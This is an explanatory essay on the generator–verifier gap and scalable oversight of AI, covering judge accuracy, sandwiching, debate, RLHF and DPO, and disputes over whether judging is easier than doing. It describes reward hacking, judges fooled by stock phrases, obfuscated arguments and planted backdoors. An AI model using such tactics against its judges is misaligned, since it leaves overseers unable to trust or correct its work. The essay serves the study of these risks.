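# How AI oversight schemes depend on judging being easier than doing

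## What is the generator–verifier gap?

The generator–verifier gap is how much easier it is to judge an answer to a task than to produce a good one. Sudoku has a large gap. Solving a hard puzzle takes a lot of trial and backtracking, but checking a filled-in grid only requires confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A child who could never have solved the puzzle can do this without trusting the solver or following the solver's reasoning.

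The gap matters for AI because much of the training of current systems depends on judging their answers. A model produces answers, a person or another model marks them, and training makes answers that get high marks more likely. If marking is easier than answering, people can in principle train a system to do work that they couldn't do themselves. If it isn't, training will reward whatever the marker mistakes for good work. Most proposals for supervising very capable AI rely on marking being easier, though researchers disagree about how generally that holds.

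The *generator* is the model that produces the answers. The *judge*, which many papers call the verifier, is the person or model whose verdict determines an output's reward or whether it is accepted. People can't mark millions of outputs, so developers often train a *reward model* on a sample of human judgements and use its scores instead of human judgements to train the generator.

*Reward hacking* means raising the score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes the worry that a model might learn to give answers that look good to a hurried human evaluator but contain systematic flaws. Cruder tricks can fool model judges. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such measurements, submitting a single symbol or a stock opening phrase in place of a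 solution got past the language model Llama-3-70B about 81% of the time on average, and past GPT-4o about 15% of the time. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three requirements for a verifier: it must track the truth, take much less effort than generating an answer, and stay reliable when a generator trains against it. Proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games meet all three. The paper argues that human raters, reward models and language-model judges all fail the last one if a generator trains against them enough.

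*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system, usually with AI help. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) adds that the supervision should stay effective after models reach broadly human-level performance.

### Three gaps that people confuse

The generator–verifier gap depends on the task, and judging isn't always easier than doing. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the answer takes about as much work as calculating it. He also gives an example where judging is harder than doing. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

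The *capability gap* is how much more capable the overseen system is than its overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) expresses it on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means the stronger side should win about ten games in eleven.

A judge can get help from a critic, typically another model that comments on the answer. The *critic–judge gap* is how much better the critic is than the unaided judge at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

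Each of these can change without the others changing. Suppose the same model writes the code for a programming exercise and the same person reviews it. Reading the code line by line is tedious, but Wei notes that with a good set of test cases, the reviewer can quickly run the tests instead. The tests widen the generator–verifier gap a lot and leave the capability gap unchanged. In the sudoku example, if a program that fills in any grid instantly replaced the human solver, the capability gap between solver and child would be enormous, but the child's check would be exactly as easy as before.

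Sudoku favors the verifier because the solver can't make the check harder. In a game that Engels and colleagues call Backdoor Code, one model plants a hidden malfunction in a program and another inspects the program for it. As general capability rose, models improved faster at planting malfunctions than at finding them. In the party game Mafia, where one player hides a secret role from the rest, models improved faster at detection than at deception. So an overseer can't use the size of the capability gap alone to predict how much trouble to expect.

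*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) clearly illustrates the role of the critic–judge gap. The paper compares a form of debate, in which a critic challenges or endorses a proposed answer before a weaker judge rules on it, with letting the judge hear only the proposer. In one pairing of OpenAI models, the larger gpt-oss-120B proposed and criticised solutions to programming problems while the smaller gpt-oss-20B judged. The larger model was more capable, solving 68% of the problems alone against 59% for the smaller one, and it was better at judging solutions than at writing them, so both of the familiar gaps were present. But as a critic it was very slightly worse than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and adding it produced no gain distinguishable from noise. A second pairing gave the same result. The paper tested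 only five pairings, and it presents the critic–judge gap as a hypothesis about when debate helps.

### Why a solve rate and a judging score don't compare

Across their pairings, Elasky and colleagues report that models that solve 60–74% of problems judge 76–91% of answers correctly. Subtracting one percentage from the other doesn't give the generator–verifier gap, because the two have different baselines. Guessing the solution to a competition programming problem scores about zero, while guessing whether an answer is right scores 50%, so a judging accuracy of 76% is only about halfway from chance to perfection. Unbalanced data can raise the judging baseline further. If a generator is right 74% of the time, a judge that approves every answer scores 74%.

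One fix is to score the judge separately on right and wrong answers. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) averages the share of right answers the judge passes and the share of wrong answers it catches. Any judge who ignores the answer gets 50% on this measure, whatever the proportion of right answers in the data.

That makes judges comparable with each other, though still not with generators. For that, Saunders and colleagues let the judge choose. The generator writes several answers to the same question, the judge picks one, and the experimenters mark the pick as they would mark any single answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses the same idea as a formal definition, with a positive gap wherever

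accuracy of the judge's pick from *n* answers > accuracy of a single answer.

Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and writes two independent answers. A judge that picks at random leaves accuracy at 60%, and a perfect judge raises it to 84%, since both answers are wrong only 16% of the time. A real judge's result falls somewhere between the two and is measured on the same scale as the generator's solve rate. This method also avoids a confusion that Saunders and colleagues point out. A judge can do well on yes/no verdicts across many questions just by identifying which questions are hard, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

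### How a good generator makes a fixed judge less useful

If a generator is right 95% of the time, 1,000 answers will include 950 right ones and 50 wrong ones. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones will accept 855 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and reject 95 right and 40 wrong. If the generator were right only half the time, the same judge would accept 450 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and reject 50 right and 400 wrong.

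| Per 1,000 answers | Generator right 95% of the time | Generator right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 855 | 450 |
| Wrong, accepted | 10 | 100 |
| Right, rejected | 95 | 50 |
| Wrong, rejected | 40 | 400 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 18.2% |
| Share of rejections that are false alarms | 70.4% | 11.1% |

With the weaker generator, a rejection nearly always means that something is wrong. With the stronger one, about 70% of rejections are false alarms, so an overseer who follows up every rejection will mostly be checking correct answers. An acceptance raises the chance that an answer is right from 50% to about 82% with the weaker generator, but only from 95% to about 99% with the stronger. Overall, a verdict provides about 0.40 bits of information about correctness with the weaker generator and 0.09 bits with the stronger.

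The judge is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in both columns. An acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 4.5 (90% divided by 20%), and a rejection divides them by 8. But the stronger generator leaves fewer errors to find and more right answers to reject by mistake. The judge's raw accuracy rises from 85% to 89.5%, but accepting every answer from the stronger generator would be right 95% of the time.

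In general, if the generator is right with probability *p*, and the judge accepts right answers at rate *τ* and wrong ones at rate *f*, the share of accepted answers that are right is

*τp* / (*τp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that this figure is also a ceiling on the success rate. A developer who draws more answers and submits one that the judge accepts can raise the rate towards this ceiling, but not past it.

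The example is too favourable to the judge in one respect, because it assumes an 80% catch rate whoever wrote the answer. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge each other's work and found that catch rates fall as generators improve. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors made by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those made by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. They compared generators on problems that all of them sometimes got wrong, so the difference isn't simply due to the strong model failing on harder problems. In the cases they examined, weak models contradicted themselves, whereas a strong model made an early mistake and built a consistent, well-organised argument on it. With a 17% catch rate, 4.6% of the answers accepted from the example's 95%-accurate generator would be wrong, compared with 5% with no judge at all.

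Elasky and colleagues argue that wrongly accepted answers do more damage than wrongly rejected ones, since rewarding a bad answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward. That's plausible but not settled. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which reports experiments training models on deliberately imperfect rewards, states that its results don't establish that false acceptances are intrinsically more harmful.

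### Sandwiching

Testing whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do requires someone who knows the right answers. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed choosing a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another, the experts. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts judge the result only at the end. The method is called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. One of Cotra's examples was laypeople overseeing health advice from the language model GPT-3.

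Bowman and colleagues ran a first, simplified trial in 2022. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions, either from specialist exams or about a 5,000-word story they had five minutes to consult. They could question a chat model freely. On the exam questions, people alone scored 57%, the model alone scored 66% with the best prompting, and people with the model scored 75%. On the story questions, the scores were 49%, 67% and 77%. Published estimates put experts at 90% on the exam questions and 94% on the story questions.

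The trial was small, and its design somewhat favored the method. Results for each task came from four people, after the researchers dropped a fifth who had outperformed the model without its help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers never would. They were overconfident too. On exam questions where their pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

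A reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) makes the gain look less like the result of oversight. On the exam questions, participants did worse when they talked to the model for more than one turn. This would fit participants answering on their own when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That habit raises the team's score without anyone catching a model error, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the people know. In the paper's own experiments, where participants knew the model was usually right, simple protocols brought no overall advantage.

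None of this counts against sandwiching as a test, and researchers still use it. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures success by how close non-expert supervision comes to expert supervision. But sandwiching can't be used indefinitely. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on supervising hard tasks, Leike (2024) points out that at some point there will be no better-informed people left to hire. Cotra hoped that techniques that work across many sandwiched tasks would keep working after that. Leike suggests planting flaws in a model's outputs and checking whether the judge prefers the untouched version. This needs no expert, but it is difficult to make planted flaws resemble those models produce naturally.

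### Gradual weakening and outright failure

As the judge's advantage shrinks, some oversight schemes undergo *gradual weakening*, in which the scheme's benefit declines smoothly towards zero and the people running it can notice the loss. Others undergo *outright failure*, in which the scheme starts to reward wrong outputs, or loses whatever guarantee it had, with no sign that this has happened.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* contains a simple model of the smooth decline. In it, a judge uses a noisy score to pick the best of many answers, and the gain in true quality is proportional to the correlation between score and quality. With a correlation of 0.5, the judge gets half the gain a perfect judge would, and with zero correlation, the pick is no better than random.

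That result depends on the judge's errors being noise that the generator can't exploit. The same paper describes a 2023 experiment in which Gao and colleagues optimised a model against a fixed reward model. The reward model's score kept rising, while a separate gold-standard measure of quality rose to a peak and then fell. A developer who watched only the reward model's score would have seen steady improvement, and until the peak, quality was in fact improving. A short trial under light optimisation therefore can't show whether a scheme will weaken gradually or fail outright.

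## Is judging easier than doing in general?

Researchers agree that some tasks are easier to judge than to do and that others are harder. They disagree about which is the normal case, and about whether the exceptions include the work people most want from advanced AI.

In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues listed the claim that evaluating is easier than doing as an assumption behind training AI with reward models. Leike later argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), an essay on OpenAI's plans, that the claim holds across many domains. OpenAI planned for AI systems to do most alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend) while people concentrated on evaluating it, which saves effort only if evaluating the research is easier than doing it.

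### Evidence from sport, work and peer review

Most of Leike's examples come from ordinary life. Spectators who could never play professional football can see who is winning. Buyers can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one. Employers spend far less time assessing staff than the staff spend working. If those assessments carried no information, companies that skipped them should outcompete the rest.

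These examples are a biased sample. Leike points out that nobody would watch a sport if they couldn't tell who was playing well, so the fact that popular sports are easy to judge is little evidence about other activities. The AI researcher John Wentworth made the general objection in 2022 that people tend to outsource the tasks that are easiest to check, because those are the ones they can profitably pay someone else to do. A survey of tasks that people already delegate will therefore overstate how many tasks are easy to judge.

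Peer review is a better test, because research is hard to evaluate. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. When the conference had two separate committees review the same papers, the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Leike finds this impressive for about an eightieth of the effort. But committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. If each accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would agree 62.5% of the time, and 77% is a bit under two-fifths of the way from there to perfect agreement. Both committees could also be wrong in the same way. Leike claims only that judging is easier than doing when the task is to write a paper that gets into NeurIPS, which is a narrower task than advancing science.

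### The argument from complexity theory

Leike also appeals to complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. P is the class of yes/no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. NP is the class of yes/no problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. One example is whether any combination of true and false values for *n* variables makes a given logical formula true. Checking one combination takes a single pass through the formula, but a brute-force search for one that works could mean trying all 2*ⁿ*. If P ≠ NP, as Leike notes most computer scientists believe, then some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

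Wentworth replied in 2022 that NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it isn't evidence of how common such problems are. As a counterexample, Wentworth pointed out that writing a program that halts is trivial, since one that prints a word and stops will do, but deciding whether an arbitrary program halts is impossible. If a checker always gave the right answer, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

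Several people replied that this compares two different things, because the writer chooses one program while the checker has to handle every program anyone could write. The program that prints a word and stops is as trivial to check as it is to write. Likewise, an overseer only has to judge the plan or program it is given, and doesn't need a method that works on all of them.

That's a good reply to the halting example, but judging really is harder in some individual cases. Anyone with a computer can pick two large primes and multiply them. Someone who sees only the product will find it very hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, because there is no easy way to check without factoring it.

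The judge can get around this by asking for the factors, since multiplying them and testing that each is prime is quick. In general, a judge can turn down a case that is hard to check and ask for an easier one. One commenter's example was asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the judge can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a judge who wants a program that halts can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt.

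Another commenter argued more formally that, for any yes/no problem, judging never has to be harder than solving if the judge can choose what counts as a proof. The judge can ignore the submitted proof and run the solver's own method. This is correct, but it assumes the judge can run that method. A weak overseer of a strong AI system usually can't, so the argument offers little help in the case where people most need it.

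Wentworth's main answer was that sending back doubtful cases doesn't work against an adversary, who will look for cases that only seem clear. The defenders of easy judging replied that someone else could point out the trick. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard because the attacker can hide it anywhere, but confirming a hole that someone has already found is much easier. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, makes the same argument about bugs in code. If a language model names the line and the input that triggers the failure, a person can check whether the bug is real.

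This makes it easier to confirm that a flaw exists, but an overseer usually wants to know that no serious flaw remains. One bad input is enough to prove that a program is insecure, but the claim that it is secure covers every input. One commenter described a loop in which an AI system reports a bug, people fix it, and the system reports another. The people never have grounds to trust the code unless they have some reason to think that the system finds and reports nearly all the flaws that matter.

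The defenders challenged Wentworth to produce a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone points it out, and nobody did. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such vulnerabilities even if they were common, so not having seen them is weak evidence that they are rare. Wentworth suggested looking at contests for deliberately unreadable code, and at jury trials, where one lawyer may correctly point out a flaw in the other's case and still fail to convince the jury. Another commenter thought juries were more likely to be unreliable for other reasons.

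Computer science therefore gives no general rule about whether judging is easier than doing. NP doesn't show that most tasks are easy to judge, nor does the halting problem show that an overseer will face impossible judgements. A judge who can reject unclear work without much loss does have an advantage, as long as the judge can tell which work is unclear.

Much of what people want from AI isn't a formal problem. Wentworth gives the example of choosing the refrigerator that best serves one's long-term values. Nobody knows how to write a test for that, so nobody could check a supposed proof that a certain refrigerator passes. As one commenter pointed out, calling this a problem outside NP is misleading. More computing power wouldn't help, because there is no precise question for the computer to answer.

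### Hidden flaws in ordinary products

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) argues that checking solutions is not generally easy, with consumer goods as the main evidence. Wentworth guesses that Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, thinks checking is generally easy, and attributes most of their disagreements about AI to this difference.

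Wentworth lists household items, including a keyboard, a desk, a carpet, a water bottle and a refrigerator, and claims that thorough research into any one of them would usually turn up flaws that make the owner's life worse and that the owner would gladly pay to remove. Buyers don't notice these flaws when they choose a product, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. For example, a badly placed chair and screen can make someone hold their neck at an awkward angle for hours. They adjust without thinking, and when their neck hurts later, the cause isn't obvious.

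Waiting to see the outcome doesn't always help either. In another of Wentworth's examples, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. When the product fails at launch, the worker who made one of the connectors still doesn't know whether that connector was at fault, and finding out would be a large project of its own.

Commenters most often objected that Wentworth had changed the claim from judging being *easier than* doing to judging being *easy*, and that hidden flaws only count against the second. People who don't know how to make a water bottle can tell whether it leaks. A commenter who shares Christiano's view wrote that hidden flaws in a refrigerator wouldn't matter to the argument unless building a better refrigerator were easier than noticing the flaws. Another said Christiano doesn't think judging is generally easy, noting that he considers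 it hard to tell whether someone is good at their job.

Christiano's objection succeeds for the claim he makes, but the problem for oversight remains because a judge can be better at judging than at doing and still miss a lot. Training then improves what the judge notices and neglects the rest, as the market does in Wentworth's account. Leike also gives an example of this. Buyers can't test nutritional supplements without laboratory equipment, and many supplements on the market don't contain what their labels list.

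It's less clear how common hidden flaws are. One commenter had the opposite experience from Wentworth's, and mostly found clever features they hadn't known about when they looked into popular products. The same commenter pointed out that almost anything looks improvable to someone with unlimited time to study it, whereas a buyer only needs to end up better off. Both sides are relying on anecdotes. Wentworth agreed that the claim is testable, but said that testing it would take thorough research into many different products.

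Some flaws also take years to appear. A commenter suggested that this is less of a problem for technical research, because tests give quick feedback on code and people can check proofs. An engineer with 45 years' experience disagreed, listing zeppelins, supersonic passenger aircraft and hydrogenated vegetable oil among the ideas that looked good until people had put huge effort into them. Both could be right if flaws in proofs tend to show up sooner than flaws in products.

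### Whether people can recognise a good alignment proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, objects that human judges can't recognise good proposals for aligning AI. If he is right, people can't safely ask AI systems for proposals and pick the best one. Christiano wrote in 2022 that he disagreed with Yudkowsky on this.

Wentworth and Christiano debated a similar objection that year, in a discussion of Leike's essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). Wentworth argued that reviewers who reward proposals for looking promising will also reward proposals that fool them. Christiano replied that in mathematics, physics and computer science, recognising good work is much easier than producing it, even without formal theorem statements, while in other fields everything rests on complicated judgements. He put alignment somewhere in the middle.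 Wentworth thought that judging is easy only in fields with precise, robust concepts, and that alignment lacks them. Christiano answered that people can recognise such concepts more easily than they can invent them.

One participant tried to quantify the danger. If 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would look promising to a reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct, a system that picks at random from the promising ones has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of picking a correct one. Selecting harder for proposals that look promising won't help, so something else has to steer the system towards correct ones. Longer review shrinks the pool of promising proposals. The participant guessed that it would contain 2³⁰⁰ proposals after the quick reviews used in training, 2²⁰⁰ after a month of Christiano's time and 2¹⁵⁰ after five years of it. Even after five years, a random pick would have about a one in a quadrillion chance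 of being correct.

All of these numbers are made up, and the conclusion depends on the system picking at random. Christiano objected that the same argument would imply that nearly all of human researchers' persuasive work is wrong, and thought this was "kind of true and kind of not true". Wentworth replied that people can examine how they arrived at a proposal, and can trust the process as well as the result. Another participant added that human researchers make honest mistakes, while training might select an AI system's proposals for looking sound when they aren't. If that's right, a reviewer could reasonably trust a colleague's proposal and distrust an identical one from a system trained to get the reviewer's approval.

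Christiano and Wentworth disagreed more specifically about how much the judge's skill matters. Christiano thought that fooling the judge is obviously easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but that doing good work rapidly becomes easier when the evaluation is long and includes well-informed critics. Wentworth thought the judge's skill was not a key consideration. They agreed that this was a crux, but neither offered data. Any improvement in judging is worth having if Christiano is right, but if Wentworth is right, better judging could make little difference until the judge is nearly perfect.

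Leike conceded part of the objection in the same discussion. A strong version of the claim says that people can avoid accepting any bad proposals, even if they reject many good ones. Leike thought this was unlikely to be true, though possible for the first systems able to do useful alignment research. Leike was more optimistic about a weaker version, in which people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at writing them. On either version, wrongly rejecting good proposals is a minor problem because the system can write more, but writing more doesn't fix the problem of bad proposals that reviewers accept.

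Leike also argues that if nobody could recognise a good alignment proposal, purely human research would struggle too, because someone who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. A participant in the earlier discussion thought people were more likely to be convinced too easily, by informal arguments with hidden flaws. The participant's example was AES, a widely used encryption standard. Designing it might have taken about a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning how to recognise a good cipher. Christiano still thought recognising good ciphers is clearly easier than designing them. The two may have been counting different kinds of effort. Checking one more cipher can take little effort once the field knows which attacks to look for, but alignment researchers may not have done the equivalent groundwork yet.

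Yudkowsky returned to the subject in August 2026, in a public debate with Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed using debate between AI systems to help human judges. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records the 90-minute event, which included a long discussion of scalable oversight. Each began by stating beliefs he expected the other to reject. Yudkowsky expected that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not achieve "superalignment", the alignment of AI far more capable than people. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

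That disagreement is about whether institutions can solve the whole problem, and someone could side with Irving without thinking that judging is easy. Irving also doesn't think there is plenty of time, and answered "Now" when 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, asked when would be the right time to slow down AI development.

Christiano doesn't think better judging is enough either. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises an interview in which Christiano expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The dispute about judging is therefore only part of the dispute about AI risk, since Christiano can think judging is usually easier than doing and still be very worried.

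### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that judging is easier than doing may mean that it's easier on average, easier for the properties that matter, or still easier when an optimiser is searching for the judge's errors.

The claim about averages is plausible for the work that people delegate to each other, even allowing for bias in what they choose to delegate. But whether judging is easier than doing can change several times within one project. A programmer in the comments on Wentworth's 2024 post described being lost when a colleague takes over halfway through writing code. If the colleague finishes the whole feature, reviewing it is much faster than writing it. It is hard to judge whether it was the right feature to build without knowing the full plan, though this gets easier after users have had it for a few months. It is harder still to judge whether the company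 is heading in the right direction. An average over these judgements wouldn't tell the programmer which ones to delegate.

The properties that matter for safety could all be among those that are hard to check. Wentworth argues that people can't safely delegate alignment work if their survival depends on even one property they can't check. Candidates include whether a system is strategically deceptive, whether it builds another AI, and whether its concepts of "human" and "dead" extend to new situations as ours do. A critic replied that strategic deception covers many behaviours, some of which people can check for. Finding the simpler kinds would give developers evidence about whether their training methods produce deception, and a reason to stop or to change the methods. The critic also pointed out that some properties are easy to check now, and that the danger would be greater if they weren't.

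I think that checking the easy properties reduces the risk, but that passing those checks doesn't show that a system is safe. Another commenter compared the situation to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which looked like an excellent investment until it collapsed.

The claim about optimisers has the least support, and Leike says that inputs designed to fool a judge may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. Go programs that play better than any human still lose to simple exploits. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know the trick would miss it in the training code. Leike also considers code that might be malicious, which a reviewer can't safely run. Rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

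Experiments haven't settled how often this happens. A system can defeat a judge with an obfuscated argument, which is a wrong argument with so many steps that neither the judge nor an honest opponent can feasibly find the flaw. Irving has written that scalable oversight experiments since the original paper on obfuscated arguments have been too underpowered to detect the problem. A judge's good record in those experiments is therefore little evidence of how the judge would do against a system that could produce such arguments.

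## When does feedback on outputs beat imitating demonstrations?

A developer can avoid much of the dispute about judging by training on demonstrations. In *imitation learning*, people do the task and the developer trains a model to produce outputs like theirs. A language model, for example, learns to predict each word of a human-written answer from the words before it. This method requires people who can do the task, but no one has to judge the model's own work during training.

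In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the model does the task and people say which of its attempts they prefer. Unlike with imitation, people need to be able to judge good attempts but not produce them. How well this works depends on how much easier judging is than doing (the generator–verifier gap) and on what kind of mistakes the judges make.

### How preference training works

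Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. It wasn't clear how to write a formula that would reward a backflip, and people would struggle to demonstrate one by working the joints of a robot shaped nothing like a human. But they can easily recognise one. The training repeated four steps:

1. The robot moves around, at first randomly, and the software records clips one or two seconds long.
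2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, or calls them equal or impossible to compare.
3. The software fits a reward model to all the choices so far.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the robot's *policy*, the rule that selects its next action, to get higher scores from the reward model.

The robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

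Step 3 uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts scores into the odds of winning a comparison. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))).

The predicted probability that a person prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between the two outputs' scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first output scores 1 point higher, and 95% when it scores 3 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

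Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used much the same steps to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. They began with imitation, training on summaries that the posts' own authors had written. Then they used reinforcement learning to maximise

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log[*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*)],

where *x* is the post, *y* is the summary, *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model now gives to that summary, and *π*₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the starting model gave to it. The second term is a penalty for drifting. If training has made a summary eight times as likely as it was at the start and *β* is 0.1, the model loses about 0.2 from its score. The penalty discourages the model from writing the same kind of thing every time, and keeps its summaries similar to the ones the reward model has seen.

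If the penalty is too weak, quality rises and then falls, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised hardest against an early reward model, its scores ended up negatively correlated with people's preferences.

It also helps to keep collecting comparisons during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it rallied endlessly. A person still comparing clips would have noticed this immediately.

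### Whether the results beat demonstrations

Stiennon and colleagues' work on summarization is a good test because people can write summaries well themselves. Judges preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the Reddit posters 61% of the time. For an imitation-trained model ten times the size, the figure was 43%. For a feedback-trained model larger than the first, it was about 65%, even after the researchers corrected for its longer summaries.

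Imitation may have done worse partly because a model trained to copy text learns from bad examples as well as good ones. Its training also doesn't distinguish an important error, such as making up a fact, from an unimportant one, such as choosing a different synonym.

But the experiment didn't test the two kinds of data on equal terms. Reddit users wrote the demonstrations, while paid labellers, trained and supervised by the researchers, spent thousands of hours comparing summaries. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. Imitating careful summaries written by the same labellers might have closed some of the gap.

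The backflip can also be demonstrated, in a sense. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) describes teaching one from a single video, with people rating how closely the attempts matched it. The video shows what a backflip looks like but not how to move the joints, so the method still needs people to judge the attempts.

Feedback on outputs only works if the reward model can represent what people recognise as good behaviour. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports training the same kind of robot to do double backflips from 300 human comparisons. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed because it couldn't track the number of rotations. One that took the history of the movement into account succeeded.

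### Why a reward model helps at all

If all the information in a reward model comes from the comparisons, it isn't obvious why developers need one. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to make preferred outputs more likely relative to rejected ones. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, this gives the same result as first training a reward model and then training the language model against it.

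Suppose there are only two outputs, and people prefer A to B 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so under the Bradley–Terry formula A's score should be higher than B's by log 4, or about 1.39. The second stage rewards the policy for high scores and for variety. In the proof's version, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to exp(score), so it produces A 80% of the time. Direct training uses the logarithm of the model's own probability as the score. To fit the same preferences, the model has to make A four times as likely as B, so it also produces A 80% of the time.

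The proof assumes that training finds the best fit and that reward models and policies are equally expressive, so that each reward function corresponds to a policy and vice versa. Sampling new outputs doesn't add information about what people want, because the reward model that labels them was trained on the original comparisons.

In practice, the two-stage method does better. Swamy and colleagues used both methods to train models to summarise Reddit posts, with the same comparisons, starting model and optimiser. For the two-stage method, they sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, this method's win rate was 10–12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed about the same when they used smaller fractions of the data.

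They tested several possible explanations. Giving direct training a second pass through the data didn't close the gap. The two-stage method also didn't improve much when they nearly tripled the number of posts it sampled summaries for, which is evidence against the idea that additional samples make optimisation easier.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* favors the explanation that the reward is simpler than the policy. In a maze, checking that a route reaches the exit without going through a wall is simpler than knowing which way to turn at every point. If a reward model can learn a simple rule from a few comparisons, training a policy against that model only has to consider policies that are best under some simple rule, while training directly on the comparisons searches among all policies. The paper's 2026 version describes the benefit as needing less data, so it should disappear with unlimited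 comparisons.

Summarising seems to fit this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the summarising model picked its best summaries about as well as reward models of its own size.

The explanation also predicts that the two-stage method should lose its lead on tasks where judging is no easier than doing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks. When they asked for two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, the lead shrank to about 1 point. They then replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. To judge by this score, a model has to know the reference summary, and could then just output that summary. In this test, the second stage gave no improvement. A further pass of direct training raised the score slightly, so the models hadn't already reached the maximum.

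This is fairly good evidence, though both changes affected more than the gap. For example, two-word summaries can't differ much in quality. All the experiments also used small models on one kind of task.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges part of the explanation. Direct training uses a model's own probabilities as a reward model, which is usually less accurate than a separate one. Razin and colleagues prove that a model doesn't have to learn to generate right answers in order to recognise them, so this can't be the reason for the lower accuracy. A model can learn to give every right answer a higher reward than every wrong one while its chance of producing a right answer grows by at most a constant factor. If that chance was negligible before training, it can remain negligible.

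One test of this used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. On new networks, models that never generated a correct route could still use their own probabilities to tell correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time. Separate reward models did so 98.0% of the time.

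Razin and colleagues think the real problem is that these models depend too much on exact wording. In one experiment, they trained models to favour responses that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed, then tested them on paraphrases of those responses. Separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly. Models that judged by their own probabilities were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

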